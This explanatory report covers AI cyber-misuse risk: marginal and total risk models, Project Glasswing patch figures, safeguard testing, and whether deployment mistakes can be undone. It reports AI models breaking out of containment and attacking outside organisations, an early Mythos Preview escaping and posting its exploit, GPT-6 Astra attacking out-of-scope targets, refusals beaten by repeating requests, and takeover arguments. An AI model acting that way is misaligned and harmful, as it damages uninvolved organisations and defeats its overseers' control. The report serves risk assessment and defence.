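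The substitutes were also cheap and had few effective safeguards. AISI estimated that a full-length range run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

This lag limits how long a closed model's marginal risk lasts. Suppose the $40 million a year in the worked example comes from attackers who have no substitute yet, and an equally capable open-weight model will arrive in 4 to 7 months. The deployment then adds about $13 million to $23 million before the substitute appears, and little after that. A developer that releases the open-weight model itself cannot use this argument, because its release gives attackers the substitute.

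The estimate may not hold for the most capable models. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its US counterpart, Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading US models. AISI also did little to optimise the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar general lag of four to eight months, but evidence from other fields cannot replace cyber tests.

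### A full model of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected yearly loss from nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it multiplies estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The method comes from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

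The most detailed case is a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. A gang of about ten people breaks in through a software flaw, encrypts the company's files, steals copies, and demands money to unlock the files and keep the copies private.

Murray and colleagues began with a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Criminals rarely publish information about their operations, so the researchers needed a chain of assumptions to estimate even the number of gangs. They started with about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply, and took about 200 of these to be gangs of the right size. They assumed that 40% of those gangs target companies like these, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.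 If each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500, the total is about 2,000 attempts a year.

To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. The steps include getting into the network, moving between machines and copying data out. The gang has to succeed at every necessary step, so the overall chance is a product:

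P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each term after the first is the chance of completing a step given that the previous step succeeded. In an invented attack with five steps and a 60% chance at each, the gang succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises every step to 70%, the overall chance more than doubles to 16.8%. If AI raises only one step to 70%, the overall chance is 9.1%. A model that is excellent at one part of an attack may therefore add little risk until it can help with the others.

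Next, the researchers asked experts how AI would change each factor. They defined levels of AI ability with tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each level, the experts assumed that an AI could solve a particular task and all the easier ones. They then gave a best guess for the factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. They made their estimates separately, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then estimated again.

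A single scenario, with ten factors and five levels of ability, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues therefore collected estimates from human experts only for the attack on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts and asked one real expert to look for implausible answers.

They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, drawing possible values at random many times and calculating the loss each time, to get a spread of possible yearly losses. Each draw used a single expert's ranges, so if an expert was pessimistic about several factors, the calculation used those pessimistic ranges together.

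With AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It rose further with an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. The factor that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. Another was a side effect of how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution with this average:

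average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the range is 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. Narrowing the range to 5 to 15 lowers the average to 10, even though the best guess is the same. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so part of the apparent fall in risk probably reflects their overconfidence.

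The human and simulated experts also disagreed about the attack on smaller companies, the only scenario both assessed. The humans expected AI to increase the total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. If the humans are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are too low.

Other simplifications push the estimates in different directions. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could use the AI without restrictions and that defenders would not adapt, which both tend to raise the estimate. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, which a developer would need to apply the method to a hosted service. On the other hand, they did not separately estimate the chance of rare, enormous losses, the input that dominated the worked example.

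They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The model is more useful for finding out where experts disagree. Someone who thinks there are 40 gangs instead of ten, for example, can change that number and see how much the estimate changes.

### When each release raises the baseline

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose five developers each release a model in turn, and each model raises the skilled attackers' success rate by one percentage point. If there are 200 attempts a year and each success causes $20 million in losses, each release adds $40 million to the expected yearly loss. Developers that accept up to $50 million in added yearly losses per release would approve all five, but the success rate would rise from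 5% to 10% and the expected yearly loss would double from $200 million to $400 million.

The problem can be worse when developers act at the same time. Suppose two developers have equivalent models, either of which would raise the success rate from 5% to 8%. Each expects the other to release, so it estimates the marginal risk of its own model as zero. Both release, and losses rise by $120 million a year. Each estimate was correct if the other release was certain, but neither developer counted the harm they caused together. Any safety policy that lets a developer take account of what competitors have released has to deal with this problem.

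The usual remedy is to track total risk as well as marginal risk, by comparing every release with one fixed baseline and with the models already available. The fifth developer in the first example would then report that its model adds $40 million and that the five models together have added $200 million. Murray and colleagues' method can produce both figures. It compares every level of AI ability with the same baseline, a world without useful AI. The difference from that baseline is the total risk, and the difference between two levels is the change in risk from moving from one to the other.

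Estimates of marginal and total risk are useful for different decisions. A developer acting alone needs the marginal estimate, because holding back its model does not remove models that others have released. A government that can set rules for all developers also needs the total, because it could prevent a series of small increases that no single company has reason to stop.

Tracking the total is harder than calculating it in an example. Murray and colleagues say that covering most of the world's cyber risk would take many more than their nine scenarios, and that criminals' methods and ransom payments change quickly. The fixed baseline also becomes more hypothetical each year, because nobody can observe how much crime there would have been without AI. A total that counts only the help AI gives attackers will overstate the net harm if the same models help defenders fix their software.

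## Judging whether the defences are ready

Defences determine how much of a deployment's added risk turns into harm, but "mature" is too vague to use in an estimate. Someone judging a deployment needs facts that others can check, such as how many known flaws software makers have repaired, how well a model's safeguards held up when skilled people attacked them, and whether the developer's models have stayed inside the environments built to contain them.

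### From a finding to a patch

Finding a flaw in a program protects nobody until someone confirms it is real, reports it to the maintainers, writes a patch, and installs it on the machines that run the program. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's scheme for letting chosen defenders use Mythos Preview before the public can. Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic used the model to scan open-source software, and it published detailed counts for most of the stages above.

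Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, confirming 1,587 (90.6%) as real and agreeing that 1,094 were high or critical. Maintainers had received reports of 530 serious flaws and patched 75 (14%). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) puts the same-day totals for flaws of every severity at 1,596 reported and 97 patched (6%).

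Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. Many were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. If the 90-day period had been the main reason, the share of patched flaws should have risen sharply by the autumn.

The public record shows no such rise. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the totals for 2 November, which separate into these stages:

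| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's total | 37,966 |
| Listed in its public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic had therefore marked 4.3% of the reported flaws as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind Poireault's article, found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 in the same period.

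The number of fixes is probably higher than the ledger shows. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, counted 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws) it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Garrity (2026) had already noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. But even if all 442 entries were fixes for reported flaws, more than 90% of the reported flaws would still lack a patch.

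Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic asks readers to trust figures without giving the details behind them. Anthropic says that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That justifies withholding details of those flaws, but it does not explain why two of the company's totals disagree.

The share of findings that turn out to be real also depends on who checks them. Anthropic now offers OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to willing maintainers without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial in which professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from 48 projects. Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had much worse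 results. Of the first 34 reports he analysed, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided.

Both results could be accurate. Experts have searched curl's code for years, so it may have fewer serious flaws left to find. A maintainer also knows which strange behaviours the program already allows for. Maintainers tend to rate findings as less severe than the model does. Garrity found that, among the findings both had rated by September, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers classed 51.3% that way. A count of "serious" flaws based on the model's own ratings could therefore be nearly twice as high as it should be.

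Human review is the bottleneck at this stage. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on 8 October that the company had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. The total then rose by up to 9,000 in 25 days. The service, OSS Scanner, speeds up reporting by leaving more of the checking to maintainers, so it helps only those with time to spare.

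Mozilla shows how much faster a well-staffed software maker can work. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes its announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 that an earlier model found. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that Mozilla's advisory credits Claude with only three CVEs, so many of the 271 were probably minor. The total is therefore better evidence of how many flaws Mozilla can fix than of how much danger it removed.

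Companies that used another Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed to the companies' control of their code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. An assessor should therefore judge readiness for the specific software that a model's users could attack. A browser maker may be ready for a flaw-finding model even if the volunteers who maintain a library it uses are not.

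### How long a patch takes to reach users

Security teams often measure how long they take to fix flaws by the mean time to remediate, the average number of days between learning of a flaw and removing it from their systems. Teams start counting at different points, so their figures are comparable only if they define the measure in the same way.

The mean can also hide the most dangerous cases. Suppose a software company has a mean of 63 days because it fixes nine flaws out of ten in 10 days and the tenth in 540. Six weeks after learning of a batch of flaws, it still has 10% of them open. Another company has the same mean but repairs a constant fraction of its remaining flaws each day. The share still open after t days is then

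share open = e^(−t/63)

After six weeks, 51% of the second company's flaws are still open. If a developer gave defenders a six-week head start, the second company would end it with five times as many open flaws as the first, even though both report a mean of 63 days. The mean also usually leaves out unfixed flaws, so a team can improve its figure by neglecting its oldest ones. The share of serious flaws still open after 30, 60 and 90 days is more informative.

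Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average is probably too low, because they had patched only 75 of 530 flaws and the slow cases could not yet be counted.

Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity, reported in October 2026 that the credit rating agency Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. On 1 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI has changed the risks they face. The NCSC told IT teams to patch within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

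Installing patches quickly matters partly because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one criminal or state-backed operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. If such an attack is ready one day after the patch is released and a hospital takes 90 days to install it, the hospital is exposed for 89 days, and writing the patch a week sooner would not shorten that period.

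Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release and more than 5,100 so far this year, compared with about 100 a month last year. These fixes improve Microsoft's code, but they also give each customer more updates to test and install, often with the same staff.

Most unpatched flaws never lead to a known attack. About 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026 are on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 it attributed to Anthropic. An organisation can therefore cut much of its risk by fixing the flaws on such lists first. But past attacks are a poor guide to future ones if AI makes it easy to exploit flaws that criminals once ignored. Attackers already got in through vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's latest survey, up from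 20% the year before, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

### What tests of safeguards can show

Developers often support claims about safeguards by citing how many hours red teams (testers who play the attacker) spent on them. Suppose testers work for 1,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, the testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 3 per 1,000 hours. Equally skilled people outside the company could then find as many as 30 in 10,000 hours.

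The testers' skill matters as much as the time they spend. Someone who knows how the classifiers work, can see why an attempt failed and is paid for success will usually learn more in a day than a novice does in a month. A test result also applies only to the version tested. Even if testers find no universal jailbreak, a narrow one may exist, and that would be enough for a criminal who wants help with one task.

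A block rate is the share of harmful test requests that the safeguards stop. It usually counts single attempts, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one works. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second update describes tests in which attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. On the same assumption, that would fit a block rate of roughly 93% per attempt. Publishing only the 93% would be truthful but could make readers far too confident in the safeguards.

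Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal. A fixed test set cannot measure how attackers adapt. It consists of known attacks, and developers may have trained the safeguards on those attacks or similar ones. The score can then keep rising without the system getting much better at stopping a new approach.

Adding more examples of the same kind does not solve the problem. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology retrained AI agents on a larger collection of prompt injection attacks. Help Net Security reports that the agents became easier to hijack in three of the four tests. The experiment tested agents rather than misuse classifiers, but it is a good reason to ask how varied a set of attacks is as well as how large.

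Safeguards also block some legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the others will stop 990 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones, so roughly 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. A developer can loosen the classifier to block fewer legitimate requests, but more harmful ones will then get through. A block rate therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks.

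These errors most affect people whose work resembles an attack. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, security professionals can apply to use its models without some of the cyber safeguards. This hinders defenders less but makes the checks on account holders more important. Criminals already get around such checks by buying access from illegal resellers, according to the NCSC.

Anthropic's own admissions are useful evidence because they gave the company reasons to delay sales. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview. In a November essay, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard"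 these models require.

In April, Anthropic planned to introduce new safeguards with a less dangerous Opus model and refine them before releasing a model like Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Such a trial can show how often the filters block ordinary users. It is a weaker test of resistance to attack, because skilled attackers have less reason to spend weeks trying to get past a less capable model's safeguards.

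### Containment failures in 2026

Models from several leading developers entered outside systems without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main disclosures. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company, according to a disclosure on 5 August. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

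The Hugging Face case showed that monitoring had failed as well as containment. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI traced it to its own AI only afterwards. A developer is not ready if the victim of its model's actions is likely to notice them before the developer does.

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. The logs were detailed enough to reconstruct what had happened, but reviewing them afterwards could not stop the intrusions. Three organisations in 141,000 runs is about one per 47,000. If each case came from a single run, a check of 1,000 runs would have missed the problem about 98% of the time. A short test without an escape is therefore weak evidence about a developer that runs its models on a huge scale.

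Meta blamed the model's internet access on a misconfiguration during tests by Irregular, an outside security firm. Containment can depend on a contractor's set-up, so an assessor should check that too. Google's tests took place four months before the public heard about the intrusions, and the company disclosed them only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Earlier disclosure could have helped other developers check their own tests over the summer.

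Working out which model was responsible can also be difficult. In September, agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research organisation Transluce saw similarities with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to them. Developers need records that let them quickly tell whether an agent was theirs.

Most of these cases arose in tests of hacking ability, so they do not show how often a customer's assistant would attack strangers. But containment should be strongest during tests, because the developer chooses the conditions and knows the model may try to break into things. The danger also exists outside tests. The Decoder reports that an early version of Mythos Preview got out of a secured environment during internal use and posted details of its exploit on public websites.

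Better containment matters more if stronger models overstep more often. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in a UK AI Security Institute simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic has since limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthens monitoring and controls. It has also given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, what Johnson describes as "employee-like access" to its models. These steps address the right problems. Outsiders could test whether they work by staging an escape and recording whether staff notice and how long they take to stop it.

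### Signals from insurers and the NCSC

When an insurer covers losses caused by AI, it risks its own money on a judgement about the defences. The terms of the policy are more useful than the fact that it exists, so an organisation should check whether they cover or exclude harm by an AI agent, how much the insurer would pay, and which controls it requires first. If the terms do not mention AI, the insurer may not have considered it.

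A refusal to insure is ambiguous too, because it may reflect weak defences or the risk that many customers will suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will seldom face more than 20. If all the customers use the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. It might reasonably refuse to cover them even if they all had good defences.

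Insurers can also reward basic precautions. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* notes that organisations with an annual turnover below £20 million automatically get cyber liability insurance if they certify all of their operations under Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic security. The insurance covers cyber liability in general, so it doesn't show that insurers consider AI agents safe.

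The NCSC's reports are a more direct signal. On 24 November 2026 it announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving agent frameworks, programs that let AI models carry out an attack in many steps. Legitimate security testers originally used these frameworks, but attackers now combine them with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

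The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. They relied on default or leaked passwords, poorly protected connections between programs and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. A company could install every patch on the day it appeared and still be open to such attacks, so an assessor should also check which of the company's systems outsiders can reach, who can log in, and whether staff can restore from backups.

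Martin also reports that the frameworks generate so much conspicuous activity that defenders can detect them easily for now, and that the NCSC thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But automated AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on, and the agency's chief technology officer for architecture expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports the agency's warning that poorly protected organisations are falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI. A national average would not show which organisations are most likely to suffer.

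Annual incident counts do not yet show the rise. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The two figures may not be comparable if the agency changed how it classifies incidents, and the latest count ended just before the increase began. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

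### A readiness checklist

An assessor can use the following table as a starting point for a hosted model with dangerous cyber abilities.

| Level of defence | Ready for general access | Ready for limited access | Not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world | Makers of critical software have patched most of the serious flaws the model can find, and most users have installed the patches | The chosen users have the staff to confirm and repair what they find | Findings pile up faster than people can check them, and nobody has a plan to change this |
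| Safeguards | Skilled outsiders who could adapt their attacks found no serious bypass in the current version, and false positives are within a published limit | Some weaknesses remain, but the developer has checked each user and can end access quickly | The developer has tested only fixed requests, or knows of a serious bypass it cannot close |
| Containment | Outsiders staged escapes, and staff detected and stopped them quickly | The model works only in restricted settings under close supervision | A recent escape has no tested remedy, or the developer cannot tell what its agents did |

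A deployment is only as ready as the weakest defence it relies on. Strong classifiers do not make up for poor containment, because a classifier that filters customers' requests may have no effect on an agent inside the company. An open-weight release relies almost entirely on defences in the outside world, so those defences have to meet the standard for general access.

By Anthropic's account in May, Mythos Preview did not meet the standard for general access because its safeguards were too weak. It could still meet the standard for limited access where partners had engineers to make repairs. The case for limited access was weaker for open-source projects whose maintainers had asked for fewer reports.

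A claim that defences are ready is weak if it describes only what the developer has built. A list of classifiers, policies and monitoring tools doesn't show whether they work, so the assessor should ask who attacked them and what happened. The claim is also weak if the developer graded itself. Anthropic's reported rate of genuine findings rose from 90.8% to 94.2% between May and November while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated in its ledger, and VulnCheck reasonably asks how the calculation treats them. Outside evaluators help most when they choose their own tests and can publish bad results.

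Finally, a claim that defences are ready needs a date and a model version. On 24 November the NCSC wrote that the tools attackers were using gave them "no new capability". A week later it described "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the AI Security Institute had built. The first statement was about attackers' current tools and the second about the newest models, but an organisation that had declared itself ready on 24 November would have had to check again on 1 December.

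## Can a mistake be undone? The argument that there are few chances

Weak defences matter less if a developer can reverse a deployment as soon as something goes wrong. Some people who work on AI security doubt that this will often be possible, and think society has only a few chances to get the most important deployments right. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall some deployments once they have happened.
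2. Security that designers leave out before a technology spreads is slow and costly to add afterwards.
3. Some failures are too large to recover from, or grow faster than people can repair them.
4. Few trials remain before AI systems can cause such a failure.

The conclusion is that developers should meet a higher standard of proof before wide deployment than after it.

This reasoning assumes that wrongly withholding a safe model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing a dangerous one. A developer can release a withheld model later, so waiting has what economists call option value, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a release. However, delay can also cause permanent losses, such as deaths that a diagnostic tool would have prevented, which narrows the difference between the two errors.

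The first premise applies mainly to open-weight models, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model, as the recall of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed.

Recovery from a failure depends partly on how soon people notice it. Suppose malicious software has infected 1,000 machines, the number grows by 10% a day, and engineers can clean 150 machines a day. If they start immediately, the infection gains 100 machines on the first day, so they make progress. If they start five days later, they face 1,610 infected machines and 161 new ones a day, and they fall further behind every day. Such a delay is realistic. In one of the containment failures of 2026, the victim noticed the intrusion before the developer had traced it to its own AI.

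The claim that few trials remain has the least evidence behind it. Establishing it would require knowing which abilities make a failure irrecoverable and how many releases away those abilities are. Test scores show how fast models are improving, but researchers do not agree on the level of ability at which failures become irrecoverable.

### Four meanings of "few chances"

In its most extreme form, the argument is that people get only one chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI system pursue aims its makers would accept. He calls the try critical because a system with the wrong aims could by then kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

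In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that earlier experience will not be enough. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. One of his examples is NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit in 1993. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had learned from earlier probes and could test parts on the ground. The best guess is that a valve leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour during 11 months in zero gravity, and that the vapours exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

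Another of his examples is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 after studying the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to send troops. The Germans crossed faster, and France fell. France could survive losing many small battles and learn from them, but it could not fight the war again.

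He thinks AI is harder than either case because the system being tested may understand its situation. A weak AI that reasons correctly will see that it could not win a conflict with people, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

Other researchers accept that a critical try may come but expect to learn more beforehand. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, readers quote Paul Christiano, who expects experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about alignment. They also quote Sam Marks, who thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky agrees that researchers learn from weaker systems, so the disagreement is about whether they learn enough. One reply points out that his historical analogies cannot settle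 this question of degree. Another notes that Germany also had only one attempt at its invasion, and it succeeded.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith argues that a critical try is alarming only if there is a substantial chance of failure and safe practice resembles the real thing too little. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned, but it is no cause for worry because poison is so unlikely. People have also got difficult things right the first time, including the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough.

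Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. A single system might have that power, or several might have it only if they coordinated. Several might also disempower humanity without coordinating, if each seized power at about the same time or over a longer period. He thinks people should try to prevent any single system from becoming that powerful by keeping the rest of the world comparatively strong. But if they rely on other AI systems to restrain it, they could bring closer another kind of critical try, in which those systems together have the same power.

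Anyone who claims there will be one fatal trial needs evidence that a system could take control even if people resisted, and that lessons from weaker systems would not carry over. Researchers can test part of the second point by using the current model's failures to predict the next model's, then checking how many they missed. But if the fatal trial happens while the company is still using a model internally, a strict standard for public release comes too late.

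"Few chances" can also refer to copies that nobody can recall. This applies to open weights, but a permanent release does not necessarily cause permanent harm. An old model becomes less dangerous once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find or attackers have something better. The argument therefore needs evidence that attackers would gain an ability they could not soon get elsewhere, and that it would remain dangerous for long enough to matter. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risk. However, other open models had similar scores, which limits how much risk this one could have added.

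A third meaning is that other people come to depend on an insecure design. A developer may be able to withdraw a model in minutes, but by then thousands of organisations may have built its weaknesses into their own systems. Evidence for this version would include how many parties would have to make changes to remove the weakness, what those changes would cost them, and how quickly organisations have made similar changes in the past.

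The last meaning is that defenders get only one head start. Selected defenders use a model first, and they lose their advantage on the flaws it can find once attackers have a comparable one. A more capable model finds new flaws and gives defenders another head start, though they may still have a backlog of repairs from the previous one. The stakes depend on when attackers will have an equivalent model and how many repairs defenders can finish by then.

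### The Collingridge dilemma and the cost of adding security later

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, people have built factories, laws and habits around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

*Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (Dempsey, 2023) describes a workshop where participants from industry and government agreed that attackers could compromise AI systems in real use. The workshop's report, which Dempsey and 16 others signed, found that knowledge of how to secure AI lagged far behind its adoption. Dempsey thought it would have been better to start addressing these risks years earlier. But most of the evidence came from academic studies, and some participants said that attackers had so many other weaknesses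 to exploit that they had little reason to target AI.

The same year, Venture in Security's *We have already failed to secure AI* went further and claimed that it would be too late to secure AI once it was widely adopted. The article compares AI to old buildings in earthquake zones. California enacted seismic safety standards about 30 years earlier, yet hospitals there were still asking for more time to comply. It also compares AI to the internet, whose designers treated security as an afterthought, and argues that nobody can retrofit the domain name system because every provider would have to change at the same time.

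The history of the internet gives only partial support to this claim. Engineers have tried to add security to at least three of its basic parts, with very different results:

| Retrofit | Available from | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted web traffic (HTTPS) | 1995 | About 40% of pages loaded in the Firefox browser in late 2015, and 81% in early 2020 |
| Signed internet routes (RPKI) | 2011 | Half of routes under the older and more common address system by May 2024 |
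| Signed domain names (DNSSEC) | 2010 at the top level | Around 4% to 5% of .com names in 2024 |

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. For 20 years it spread slowly, partly because site owners had to buy certificates and install them by hand. At the end of 2015 a non-profit service, Let's Encrypt, began issuing free certificates automatically. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser started labelling all unencrypted pages "not secure". Switching to HTTPS protected a site's visitors immediately, whatever other sites did, and a few browser makers could put pressure on all the owners who had not switched.

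Routing is harder to secure because the protection depends on other network operators. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can reach, and the original system accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 a Pakistani telecoms company trying to block YouTube at home accidentally diverted YouTube's traffic from around the world to itself. With RPKI, the holder of an address publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. The record helps only where other networks check it and reject false announcements. Even then, it confirms only where a route ends, not the path the traffic takes.

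The domain name system translates readable addresses into the numbers that computers use. DNSSEC adds signatures so that an attacker cannot forge the answer. Venture in Security was wrong that it required everyone to change at the same time. But a domain's owner has to sign it, and the service that looks up the address has to check the signature. In 2024, about a third of internet users had a service that did so, according to measurements by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. A mistake by the owner can take the site offline, which is a strong reason not to sign while few users benefit.

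Adding security later is therefore slow when the benefit depends on many others acting, but it can be fairly quick when each adopter benefits even if others don't adopt it and a few companies can push the rest to follow. Even the successful case took 25 years to get from its first version to 81% of pages, although half of that growth came in the last five years.

AI has problems of both kinds. A developer can add a misuse classifier to a hosted model for every customer at once, which is easier than anything browser makers had to do. An organisation that restricts its agents' permissions benefits immediately, though it has to rework its own systems. A scheme that let websites verify whom an agent was acting for would be more like DNSSEC, because agents would have to provide proof and websites would have to check it. Prompt injection could be the hardest to fix, since a robust defence may need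 a different kind of model as well as changes to the programs built around it.

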